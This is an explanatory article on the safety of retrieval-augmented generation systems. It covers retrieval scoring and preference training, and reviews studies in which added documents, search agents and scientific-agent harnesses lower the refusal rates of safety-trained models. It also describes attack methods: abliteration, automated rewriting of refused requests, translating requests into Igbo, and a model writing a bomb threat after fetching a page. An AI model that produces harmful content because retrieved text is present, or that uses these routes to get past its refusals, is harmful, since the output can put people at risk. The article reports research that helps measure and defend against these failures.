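# Safety alignment of retrieval-augmented generation systems, and algorithms that align them online

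## Retrieval-augmented systems and the meanings of "alignment" and "online"

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a technique for answering questions with a language model. A search component fetches documents relevant to the question, and the model writes its answer with those documents in its input. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the technique in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They distinguished parametric memory, which is what a model stored in its weights during training, from non-parametric memory, which is a searchable collection of text outside the model. An operator can replace the collection without retraining the model, so a system can answer from last week's documents even if its model finished training a year ago. Developers have built RAG systems for medical question answering, legal drafting, school chatbots and financial summaries,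 according to the survey *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

The language model in a RAG system has usually been trained to decline harmful requests. Whether that training still works when documents are added to the prompt is a separate question from whether it keeps working as the system learns from its users. The two questions are easy to confuse because "alignment" has at least two meanings in work on RAG and "online" has three.

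### One query through the pipeline

Before anyone asks a question, software splits the source files (PDFs, web pages, Word documents) into chunks, converts each chunk into a vector, and stores the vectors in a database. Lewis and colleagues split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into about 21 million passages of 100 words each.

Now suppose that a warehouse employee asks the company's assistant which cleaning products must not share a shelf. The retriever, the component that selects candidate documents from the collection, has two common ways to proceed. The older one is keyword matching, and its standard formula is BM25. For a query q and a document d, BM25 adds up a score over every word t in the query:

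score(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) · f(t, d) · (k₁ + 1) / ( f(t, d) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |d| / avgdl) )

Here f(t, d) is the number of times the word t occurs in the document d, |d| is the document's length, and avgdl is the average document length in the collection. IDF(t) is a weight that is larger for rarer words, so "shelf" counts for more than "which". The constant k₁ sets how quickly further repetitions of a word stop adding to the score, and b sets how heavily the formula discounts long documents. BM25 ignores word order and synonyms. A safety sheet about "storage of incompatible chemicals" scores zero if it shares no word with the employee's question.

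Dense retrieval gets around this with embeddings. One neural network, E_q, turns the query into a list of numbers, and another, E_d, does the same for each document. The relevance score is the inner product of the two lists, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products:

Rel(q, d) = ⟨E_q(q), E_d(d)⟩

The networks are trained to give a question and the passages that answer it a high inner product, so the safety sheet can now rank near the top even if it shares no words with the question. With either method, the retriever returns the k best-scoring documents. Lewis and colleagues trained with k set to 5 or 10.

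Many systems then add a reranker, a second model that reorders the k candidates and keeps the best m. The retriever's ranking is rough because it has to score millions of documents quickly, while the reranker can make a closer comparison because its list is short. Some rerankers score each document by itself ("pointwise") and others score the list as a whole ("listwise"). Reranking is optional. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), which compares models with and without retrieval, passes the top five BM25 paragraphs straight to the model.

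All of these scores measure relevance, and none includes a term for harm. The employee who wants to keep two bottles apart and a person who wants to know which two to mix will probably get the same safety sheet. Any refusal has to come from another part of the system, usually the generator, which is the language model that writes the answer.

Before the generator runs, a template joins the pieces into one prompt. In the notation of An and colleagues, slightly simplified, the response r is

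r = G(i ⊕ D ⊕ q)

where G is the generator, i an instruction, D the retrieved documents, q the user's query, and ⊕ the template that strings them together. Their sample instruction reads "Answer the following question. You should only use the following documents." A bare model, with no retrieval, produces

r = G(i′ ⊕ q)

with a different instruction i′. Two things change between these lines, and it is easy to notice only one of them. The documents D appear, and the instruction also turns from "answer this" into something closer to "summarise what these sources contain on this". If a model refuses a request in one setting and answers it in the other, either change could be responsible.

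Telling a model to use only the documents does not remove its other knowledge. Lewis and colleagues observed their system giving correct answers that were in none of the retrieved passages and so must have come from its parameters. Some operators tell the model to combine the documents with what it already knows. In a search agent, the language model also writes its own search queries, often over several rounds, and D grows as it works.

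### How a bare model learns to refuse

A freshly pretrained model only continues text. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a large base model that was given the start of a sentence about the American president in 2006. The model produced the right name, then continued with state governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. Developers turn such a model into an assistant in several stages. Safety alignment takes place during these stages and trains the model to decline harmful requests while still helping with legitimate ones.

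Supervised fine-tuning comes first. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to make each answer more probable, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). In safety training, the prompts are harmful requests and the good answers are refusals.

The next stage works on comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) lay it out in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the fine-tuned model produces two answers to a prompt x, and a human labeller marks one as better. The result is a preference pair: y_w, the preferred response, and y_l, the dispreferred one. A separate network, the reward model R, then learns to give the preferred response the higher score, on the assumption that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model:

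P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = σ( R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l) )

The logistic function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so a large gap in reward means near-certainty about the choice. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model π_θ to maximise

E[ R(x, y) ] − β · KL( π_θ(y | x) ‖ π_ref(y | x) )

The first term is the average reward of the model's own answers. The second penalises drift from π_ref, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The reward model only approximates human judgement and is accurate only for text similar to its training data, so without the penalty, training can produce bad answers that score well.

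Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution of the maximisation problem above:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( R(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, there to make the probabilities add up to one, and nobody can compute it in practice. But the equation can be turned around to express the reward through the model:

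R(x, y) = β · log( π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Z(x) is identical in both, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that ordinary training software can minimise directly:

L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β · log( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β · log( π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ) ]

In this loss:

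- x is the prompt, y_w the preferred response and y_l the dispreferred one;
- π_θ is the model in training, and π_θ(y | x) the probability it gives to response y;
- π_ref is the frozen reference model;
- β sets how strongly the training holds the model to the reference;
- σ is the logistic function, and E averages over all the triples (x, y_w, y_l) in the dataset.

At the start of training, π_θ equals π_ref, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. If x is a harmful request, y_w a refusal, y_l a compliant answer and β is 0.1, then doubling the probability of the refusal and halving that of the compliant answer lowers the loss to about 0.626. Each update gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks incorrectly. A dataset also needs pairs that discourage over-refusal, which means declining legitimate requests. In these pairs, x is a legitimate request, y_w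 a helpful answer and y_l a refusal. Without them, the easiest way to lower the loss is to refuse everything.

Most of the data for this training contain a request and no documents. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a typical set of about 5,000 harmful instructions, each paired only with a refusal. A language model wrote a further 5,200 prompt-response pairs for the safety dataset *Aegis2.0* (2025). These prompts also come without documents, and the responses decline, explain the likely consequences or redirect the user to something safer.

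The x in the DPO loss can be any text, including a prompt with five retrieved paragraphs in it. But in safety training data x usually has the form i′ ⊕ q, while in a deployed RAG system it has the form i ⊕ D ⊕ q. A model can generalise from one to the other, but An and colleagues found that safety training does not reliably carry over, and Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *RAG-Safety-Bench*.

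### Two meanings of "alignment"

Safety alignment, then, concerns which requests a system declines. A DPO run on pairs of refusals and compliant answers is an example.

Much of the RAG literature uses the word for something else, the fitting of the components to one another. This is retriever-generator alignment, and the 2020 system already had it. Lewis and colleagues trained the retriever and the generator together, with no labels to mark the right document for a question. For a question x with known answer y, they computed

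p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the top-k documents z, p(z | x) is the retriever's weight on a document and p(y | x, z) is the generator's probability of the answer given that document. Training raised p(y | x). When a document made the correct answer more likely, its weight went up, and the retriever gradually came to favour the passages that this particular generator could use. To save computation they kept the document vectors fixed and updated only the query network and the generator.

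The training target throughout is the correct answer. If the training questions are harmless, as they are in the usual question-answering sets, the procedure doesn't teach the system when to decline. A team can therefore call a RAG system well aligned and mean only that it answers trivia questions accurately. *DMA* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2025) uses "alignment" a little more broadly, to mean ordering the documents to suit the system's users without changing the generator. This meaning is still much closer to fitting components to each other than to safety.

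Retrieval can also serve to align a model, as in RAG-Pref, an algorithm that Halloran (2026) presents in *Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting language models to tools and data.) While an ordinary RAG system searches for facts, RAG-Pref searches for examples of preferred and dispreferred behaviour and puts them into the prompt with an instruction to follow the former and avoid the latter. The model need not be answering from a document collection. A title that contains both "retrieval-augmented" and "alignment" may therefore describe either making a RAG system safer or using RAG to make a model safer. Success at the second is no evidence about the first until someone tests the method with ordinary documents in the prompt as well. Halloran similarly distinguishes RAG-Pref from work that tunes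 the components of RAG systems and from work that uses RAG to generate preference data for later training.

### Three meanings of "online"

In the training literature, "online" describes where the example answers come from. Ordinary DPO is offline because it trains on a fixed set of answer pairs, which may have come from an older model or a different one. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) defines online methods as those that train on samples from the current model. The original form of RLHF does this, as does Online DPO, a variant that generates new answers during training and has them judged immediately. A less ambiguous name for this is on-policy training. It provides feedback on mistakes the model actually makes, whereas a fixed dataset may contain only the mistakes of its predecessors. All of this training can happen in a laboratory before release, without any users.

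A different group of researchers says "online" of methods that involve no training whatever. Halloran describes RAG-Pref as "online (training-free)" and sets it against DPO, which counts as offline because it changes the weights beforehand. The clearer term is inference-time alignment: steering a frozen model while it answers. Putting examples into the prompt is one way to steer. Another intervenes in the choice of each token, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the general rule for it:

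score(next token) = log π_ref(next token | text so far) + w · R(text so far with that token)

The first part of the score is the frozen model's own preference, the second is a reward function, and w sets the balance between them. A simpler method, best-of-N sampling, draws several complete answers and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. Each of these methods affects only the answer being generated, so the thousandth user gets the same model as the first unless an operator has edited the examples or the reward function in between.

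Most people outside the field would expect "online" to mean deployment-time learning, in which the system changes as a result of feedback gathered while people use it. The example from RAG is Bai and colleagues' DMA, which updates the ranking of documents from users' reactions, such as thumbs-up votes and requests to regenerate an answer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a fuller version outside RAG, for a coding model in a code editor. They release a version of the model, convert users' reactions into rewards, update all the weights, test the result for regressions and release it again. The cycle takes about five hours. Their company, Cursor, has called such frequent releases unusual and says most providers train on static datasets or paid labellers' work and release a new model every few months.

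These meanings can overlap. The Composer cycle is deployment-time learning and is also on-policy, because it is short enough that the model being trained is the same, or nearly the same, as the one that produced the data. But an algorithm can also learn from real users without being online in any of the three senses. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to learn from users' follow-up messages, such as a complaint that an answer ignored the requested format. One version of the algorithm updates the model after each new message. Another, which is not online in any of these senses, trains on stored conversations in which older models from a different developer wrote the answers.

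These differences matter a great deal for safety. If on-policy training ends before release, as it does when no users are involved, a developer can test the finished model and know that users will get the same one. A steered frozen model also stays the same, though its behaviour depends on what the steering adds to each prompt. A system that learns during deployment can change after it is tested, so earlier results may no longer apply. The feedback it learns from may also be unrelated to safety or work against it, since a user who asks for something dangerous and receives it has good reason to rate the response positively.

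It is an open question whether any existing algorithm keeps a RAG system safe while it learns in use. To show that one does, a researcher would have to let the system learn from feedback with retrieved documents in its prompts, then measure its harmful rate and over-refusal again. The harmful rate is the share of responses to harmful requests that a judge labels unsafe. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, must also be measured because a system that declines everything has a harmful rate of zero but is useless. Higher accuracy or user satisfaction would not show that the system is still safe, because a retriever that gets better at finding the right page may also get better at finding it for people who make harmful requests.

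## How retrieval changes what a safety-trained model refuses

Restricting a language model to carefully vetted documents does not necessarily make its answers safer, even if the documents contain little that could help anyone do harm. An and colleagues tested eleven models, and most became less safe with retrieval. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of harmful questions by itself and to 9.2% with five Wikipedia paragraphs in the prompt.

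### Eleven models with and without Wikipedia

The 5,592 questions came from nine existing datasets and covered 16 categories of risk, from malware to unlicensed legal advice. BM25 retrieved paragraphs from a June 2024 copy of English Wikipedia. Each model answered under three otherwise nearly identical instructions, which told it to use only its own knowledge, only the retrieved paragraphs, or both. Llama Guard 2, a classifier built by Meta, labeled the answers as safe or unsafe.

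The two instructions that came with documents produced nearly the same unsafe rates, so the order to use *only* the documents can't be what weakened the refusals. The remaining possible causes are the documents themselves and the broader task of answering from sources, which other researchers have since tried to separate in controlled tests.

Eight of the eleven models changed markedly. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers for each model. Its last column is the average of the previous two, weighted by how often the retriever returned harmless and harmful documents.

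| Model | No documents | Harmless documents | At least one harmful document | All questions, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3 | 7.8 | 26.1 | 8.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 | 9.2 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5 | 2.7 | 11.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 | 8.4 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 3.5 | 11.7 | 49.2 | 13.7 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 | 12.8 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 8.7 | 19.9 | 60.3 | 22.0 |
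| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 | 37.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 | 2.9 |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.5 | 36.7 | 76.9 | 38.8 |

The obvious suspect is bad documents. To check, An and colleagues had two models look for harmful answers in the retrieved paragraphs, counted a paragraph as harmful only if both flagged it, and corrected false alarms by hand. Only 5.3% of the five-paragraph sets contained a harmful answer to the question. For Llama-3-8B, the overall rate then works out as

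0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% = 7.48% + 1.67% ≈ 9.2%

The first term, from harmless documents, is about 82% of the total, with roughly 418 unsafe answers written from harmless paragraphs and 93 from harmful ones. If an operator removed every harmful paragraph, and the model then answered the affected questions unsafely as often as it does the rest, the rate would fall only to about 7.9%, still about 26 times the rate without documents.

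Harmful documents seem to make unsafe answers more likely, but the gap between 7.9% and 31.5% probably overstates their effect. Most of them were retrieved for questions about malware, which was already one of Llama-3-8B's weakest categories without any documents. The model might have answered some of those questions unsafely whatever the retriever returned.

In a sample of cases, An and colleagues saw models produce harmful answers from harmless documents in two ways. In some cases, the model repurposed information from the documents. For example, when asked how to evade the police in a car chase, a model used a passage about officers tracking vehicles by GPS to produce advice on using GPS to escape. In other cases, the model was told to use only the documents but added harmful material from its own memory, which it had not provided when it had no documents.

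Retrieval also spread unsafe answers across more categories, which the overall rate doesn't show. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers in 7 of the 16 categories without documents and in all 16 with them. The pattern differed between models even though all of them received the same paragraphs, which is further evidence that the documents' content doesn't fully explain the change. The models ranked in mostly the same order of safety with and without documents.

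Retrieving less text doesn't solve the problem. An and colleagues varied the number of retrieved paragraphs and found that one was enough to change a model's behaviour substantially, and that unsafe answers became more likely as they added more paragraphs.

Three models hardly changed, each for a different reason. Zephyr rarely refused even without retrieval, because its developers had built it on a Mistral model without keeping the safety training. Gemma looked safe because it was bad at using documents. On 445 harmless trivia questions whose answers were in the retrieved paragraphs, Gemma answered 42.5% correctly and refused 22.2%, often because it wrongly concluded that the paragraphs were irrelevant. The other ten models each answered at least 63.6% correctly and refused fewer than 5%. Evaluators who measure only the rate of harmful answers, without a test like this, can mistake a model's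 poor use of documents for caution.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the more interesting exception, had the highest accuracy on the trivia questions, 77.8%, but gave unsafe answers to only about 1% of the harmful ones. A model can evidently be good at reading documents and keep most of its refusals, although the experiment doesn't show what in Claude's training made the difference.

An and colleagues optimised adversarial prompts against a model without retrieval, and most of them failed once the prompt also contained documents. Testers who attack only the model without retrieval therefore learn little about the RAG system built on it.

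The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Llama Guard 2 agreed with a second automated judge on 85% of responses, which is decent but leaves room for error at rates this low. The 16 categories also include tailored financial advice and political campaigning, and a bank or a campaign office might want some of those answers. An and colleagues note that legal questions may be appropriate for a system that retrieves from statutes. These problems are unlikely to explain the thirtyfold rise for Llama-3-8B, but they may explain a difference of one or two points between models.

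### Agents that choose their own searches

That experiment used Wikipedia, which is a mild test, and software ran exactly one keyword search per question. A search agent decides whether to search and can reach the open web. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) built search agents from five small models: Qwen2.5-3B, LLaMA3.2-3B, Gemma3-4B, Mistral0.3-7B and GPT-4o-mini. One kind of agent searched Wikipedia, and two kinds searched the web through DuckDuckGo.

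For comparison, they also ran "uncensored" copies of the four open models, which other developers had made by abliteration. This method removes the internal directions that a model uses to refuse and leaves the rest of its weights mostly unchanged. If a search agent refuses no more often than an uncensored copy without search, retrieval has undone about as much of the safety training as abliteration would.

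Two of the four benchmarks concern harm. XSTest provided 200 unsafe prompts, and SafeArena 250 harmful tasks for web agents, such as spreading misinformation or harassing someone. A separate language model, Prometheus-7B, graded the responses. The table shows the percentage of SafeArena tasks refused, with ranges across the three kinds of agent.

| Model | No search | Search agents | Search agents with safety prompt | Uncensored, no search |
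|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90 | 62–72 | 65–82 | 10 |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | 82 | 61–65 | 75–82 | 58 |
| Gemma3-4B | 88 | 57–63 | 78–79 | 24 |
| Mistral0.3-7B | 86 | 47–57 | 55–70 | 46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75 | 57–68 | 68–73 | – |

Every model refused less often with search. On XSTest, refusal rates also fell, from 95–98% without search to 78–89% with it for four of the models, and to 55% for one Qwen agent.

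On SafeArena, the refusal rates of LLaMA and Mistral agents fell close to those of their uncensored copies, but Qwen agents stayed more than 50 points above theirs and Gemma agents more than 30. Yu and colleagues describe this as a fall to uncensored levels, which is only partly right. The uncensored level is also easier for some models to reach than others, since the "uncensored" LLaMA still refused 58% of the tasks.

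On the other two benchmarks, which concern social bias, some agents refused less often than the uncensored copies. LLaMA agents refused 45–50% of the questions in one set, against 74% for the uncensored copy. These results are weaker evidence about safety than the SafeArena figures because Yu and colleagues removed the questions' fictional scenarios to make them searchable, leaving questions such as whether men or women are more likely to be secretaries. That question has a statistical answer, and looking it up and reporting it is not obviously wrong.

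A lost refusal doesn't always mean a harmful answer. In a supplementary test with a dense retriever, the LLaMA agent's refusals on XSTest fell from 97% to 68%, but its average harmlessness score fell only from 4.83 to 4.59 on a five-point scale. Both fell further on SafeArena, where refusals went from 82% to 36%, below the uncensored copy's 54%, and the score went from 4.65 to 3.54. So, at least for this model, the effect isn't limited to keyword search, the only kind of retrieval An and colleagues had tried.

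The simplest remedy is to prompt the agent to be careful. Yu and colleagues added one instruction to consider ethical, legal and safety concerns before writing a search query, and another to check the finished answer for accuracy and ethical problems. These instructions usually helped, though unevenly. One LLaMA web agent's refusal rate on SafeArena rose from 61% to 82%, the same as without search, while a Mistral web agent's rate fell from 57% to 55%. The GPT-4o-mini Wikipedia agent refused 76% of XSTest with the safety prompt and 85% without it, though the margins of error overlap. An operator would therefore have to test such a prompt on the actual system before relying on it.

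With LLaMA, one retrieved document accounted for most of the drop in refusals, and retrieving ten documents in each of four rounds of searching lowered refusals only slightly further. Optimising the agent's queries raised the share of relevant documents that appeared in the top five from 17% to 50% without making the model less safe, and the safety results often improved a little. This is mild evidence that a more accurate retriever is not automatically more dangerous, though it comes from a single three-billion-parameter model.

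Model size may matter more. Across Gemma models from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, the refusal gap between the bare model and the Wikipedia agent shrank from 31 points to 6 on XSTest and from 58 to 21 on SafeArena. Yu and colleagues stress that the gap never closed, but given the trend, much larger and newer models might refuse almost as often with retrieval as without it.

### What is known about current models

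The models discussed so far are all old by the standards of late 2026. A simple experiment could settle whether the problem persists by giving a current frontier model the same harmful requests with search off and then on, and comparing how often its responses are harmful. There appears to be no published comparison of this kind for the leading models. The system cards that developers publish with each release include safety tests, but these vary conditions other than whether search is on.

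Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, for example, reports that 94.67% of responses to harmful single-message requests were harmless through the API with no system prompt, compared with 99.53% with the claude.ai app's system prompt. Refusals of legitimate requests rose only from 0% to 0.34%. So the text around a request can strengthen a model's refusals as well as weaken them, and this prompt helped more than those Yu and colleagues wrote for much smaller models. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search, and a high score in the app is not evidence that the model still refuses harmful requests after retrieving pages.

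OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers harmful requests in chat and in agentic use, where the model takes actions with tools. Astra did at least as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across these evaluations, but a comparison between models doesn't show how search affects either one. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports a violation rate of 0.00 on harmful chat requests and 0.30 on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks. Agentic use may weaken refusals, but the two tests use different requests, so the tasks alone could explain the gap.

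Evaluators can compare models that both have search. OpenAI's 2025 system card for *ChatGPT agent*, for example, compares the agent's rate of false statements with that of an older model that also had browsing enabled. The same comparison on harmful requests would show whether the models differ in what they refuse when both can search.

Academic tests come closer. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, gave ten models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a web page that directly assists the harm. A model can stop such a request at two points, by declining to fetch the page or by fetching it and then declining to help. With requests in English, the results for four commercial models were as follows:

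- Claude Haiku 4.5 fetched the page for 21% of requests and gave a harmful answer in 44% of those cases.
- Claude Sonnet 4 fetched it for 49% and gave a harmful answer in 21%.
- GPT-4.1 fetched it for 46% and gave a harmful answer in 47%.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash fetched it for 40% and gave a harmful answer in 74%.

Multiplying the rate at which a model fetched pages by its rate of harmful answers after a fetch gives the share of all requests that ended in a harmful answer from a fetched page. This share was about 10% for both Claude models, 22% for GPT-4.1 and 29% for Gemini. Haiku fetched pages less often than Sonnet but gave harmful answers much more often when it did, so a test of only the final answers after a fetch would have ranked Haiku far below Sonnet on safety.

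These rates depend heavily on language. When Nawal and colleagues translated the requests into Igbo and left the pages in English, Haiku fetched pages for 77% of the requests and answered 80% of those harmfully, or roughly 62% of all requests. These figures can't be compared with the Wikipedia results, because the researchers picked pages that help with the harm and 80 of the requests concern copyright. The experiment also had no matching run without retrieval, so it shows that these models can fail after retrieving a page, but not how much the page contributed.

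Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) ran a matched comparison on newer models, though it tested something broader than search. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, they gave 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, first on their own and then inside five scientific agent harnesses, the software and prompts that connect a model to tools, databases and other outside information. They counted a request as successful if any of three attempts produced a harmful answer.

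On plain requests, the DrugAgent harness raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 2% to 72%. It raised the rate by 46 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and by 18 for GPT-5.6-Luna. None of the harnesses, including DrugAgent, raised the rate for GPT-6-Luna, the newest of the four models. This suggests that GPT-6-Luna had stopped making the kind of mistake that the 2025 studies documented, at least for chemistry questions asked outright.

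It did less well when Lee and colleagues ran an automated attacker that rewrites a refused request based on the model's previous replies. The attacker succeeded on 2% of requests against GPT-6-Luna without a harness, and on 8% to 30% inside the harnesses. The test used only 50 requests, so 8% is just three more successes than 2%, but 30% is fourteen more, which is harder to attribute to chance. A harness changes the instructions, context, tools and number of model calls all at once, so Lee and colleagues could not say which change was responsible.

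## Why retrieved text weakens refusals

Even when a system only adds a few paragraphs to a prompt, it is unclear why the model refuses less often. Researchers have proposed four main explanations:

- The documents contain the harmful answer, and the model passes it on.
- Safety training mostly uses short prompts, so a long context takes the model outside the conditions in which it learned to refuse.
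- Text on the topic of the request, even harmless text, activates harmful knowledge that the model already has and would otherwise withhold.
- A model that has started on a task, for instance by fetching a page for it, is committed to finishing it.

The remedy depends on the cause. If the harm comes from the documents, an operator can clean up the collection. If the cause is the length of the retrieved text, the retriever can return less. Neither step would do much about activated knowledge, because a retriever is meant to find text on the topic. If the cause is commitment, the agent would have to work in a different order.

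Retrieved text can't weaken refusals only by supplying unsafe answers, since most of the unsafe answers that An and colleagues recorded came with harmless paragraphs in the prompt. Another of their results hints that the text activates knowledge the model already has. When they paired harmless trivia questions with five random paragraphs and told Llama-3-8B to use only those, it answered 0.3% of the questions correctly, so it hardly drew on its memory. But in the car-chase example, where the prompt contained five harmless paragraphs about chases and related subjects, most of the advice it gave was in none of them. An and colleagues did not try random paragraphs with harmful questions, which would have shown whether the paragraphs' topic made the difference.

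They suspect that a model takes relevant documents as a sign that the topic is safe, and that summarising sources differs too much from the tasks in safety training for refusals to carry over. Yu and colleagues similarly suggest that retrieved text shifts the model's role from judging a request to synthesising information, or that instructions to retrieve and answer outweigh those about safety. These explanations resemble commitment, but they apply even when the model makes no tool call.

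### The same questions with four kinds of context

Indira Saravanan and Fraser ran the missing test with RAG-Safety-Bench, a benchmark that has no retriever. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read Wikipedia articles and wrote harmful questions that those articles could help to answer. Each model then received each question in four conditions:

- with no documents;
- with the one article that contains the answer;
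- with two or three articles on the same topic that don't contain the answer;
- with up to three random articles on harmless subjects, such as arboretums.

Nearly a third of the 987 questions concern explosives, so the reported results use a balanced set of 346 questions from 20 categories of harm. GPT-4.1-mini judged that the answer-bearing articles fully answered 200 of these questions and partly answered the other 146, and that the on-topic articles answered none. The test covered five open models, and a response counted as harmful if at least two of three safety classifiers flagged it.

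All five models gave harmful responses most often when the prompt contained the answer and least often when it contained random articles. With on-topic articles, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B were about as harmful as they were without documents, or less so. Phi-4-14B was slightly more harmful, though its rate of harmful responses stayed very low, and only Qwen-2.5-7B became clearly more harmful.

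Indira Saravanan and Fraser also measured accuracy, which is easy to mistake for harmfulness. A response to a harmful question is accurate if it conveys the specific content of the reference answer, even if it also includes warnings. The table gives the percentage of accurate responses, so a lower percentage is safer.

| Model | No documents | Article with the answer | On-topic articles | Random articles |
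|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

The harmfulness rates are lower than these, partly because the classifiers missed some responses about nonviolent crimes and some with a disclaimer about educational use. With on-topic articles, Qwen's harmfulness rose clearly but its accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that most of the additional harmful responses did not contain the answer the user wanted. In one case, Qwen without documents refused to explain how to disperse a chemical agent. With on-topic articles, it noted that they lacked the information and then listed general steps anyway. With random articles, it also noted that the information was missing, but listed no steps.

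Qwen's reply to the random articles suggests that such replies may not be evidence of safety. A model can decline because it is unwilling to help or because it can't find the answer. Refusals for the second reason became more common with on-topic articles and more common still with random ones. For example, when Phi had no documents, it refused on ethical grounds to answer a question about causing fatal car accidents. When it had articles about gardening, it replied that they did not cover the subject. The prompt included an instruction to use only the documents, so the second reply follows that instruction and is little evidence of what Phi would do with a more useful article.

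For the same reason, the random condition is only a weak test of context length. Indira Saravanan and Fraser conclude that length alone doesn't make models unsafe, but a model that follows the instruction can't answer a question about explosives from documents about birds, however long they are. The random articles may also have been shorter. In the only full record printed in the paper, they total about 8,300 characters, while the on-topic articles total about 33,900.

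The three classifiers often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when two classifiers always agree, was 0.66 for Llama Guard and WildGuard but only 0.47 and 0.48 for the pairs that included ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of responses about fraud and scams, while the other two flagged about 15%, and it flagged chemical-weapons responses about twice as often as the others did. The conditions ranked in broadly the same order under all three, so the comparison between kinds of document is more reliable than any single rate.

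Indira Saravanan and Fraser expected the models that were best at using documents for harmless questions to be the most accurate on harmful ones too. They instead found a correlation of −0.70, which may mean that more capable models have better safeguards. This result deserves little weight because it comes from only five models. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.98 to +0.48, so the true relationship could be strongly negative, absent or moderately positive.

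### Which page the model reads, and when it fetches it

RAG-Safety-Bench pastes documents into the prompt, so it can't test commitment. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, designed a framework called AgentREVEAL that can. They paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages on the same topics and rated each page's stance, from 1 for pages that discourage the act to 5 for pages that provide what the request asks for. Eight open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, then answered in four conditions:

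- In Control, the model receives only the harmful request.
- In Inline, the prompt contains the text of the page and the request.
- In Agent, a single message gives the page's address and the request, and the model fetches the page before it answers.
- In DEFER, the first message asks only for the page, and the harmful request comes in the next one.

GPT-4o scored every response for harm from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The averages were 1.80 for Control, 2.47 for Inline, 2.66 for Agent and 2.44 for DEFER. Most of the rise from Control to Agent therefore comes from having the page in the prompt. Fetching the page in response to the harmful request adds about 0.2, and fetching it beforehand removes that increase.

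Nawal and colleagues attribute this last difference to commitment, but the second message in DEFER might also help by giving the model another chance to refuse. To test this, they put a harmless exchange before the usual Agent message, which lowered harm by 0.10 on average across six models, compared with 0.29 for DEFER. They also pasted in pages labelled as tool output, without a real tool call, and the Agent condition was still more harmful in eight of nine models, though never by more than 0.33. The effect of commitment looks real but modest, and it may matter less in larger models, since the gap between Agent and DEFER shrank from 0.41 in the smallest Qwen model to 0.21 in the largest. Separating the two steps doesn't seem to reduce accuracy much, if at all. On a small set of trivia questions, it raised average accuracy from 68.5% to 85.0%.

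The pages had a larger effect, even when they opposed the request. In the Agent condition, pages that discourage the harmful act raised average harm from 1.80 to 2.25, and pages that directly enable the act raised it to 2.91. For example, Qwen-2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat when it had no page, but wrote a detailed one after it fetched a fire-safety company's plan for responding to bomb threats, which contains nothing about writing them.

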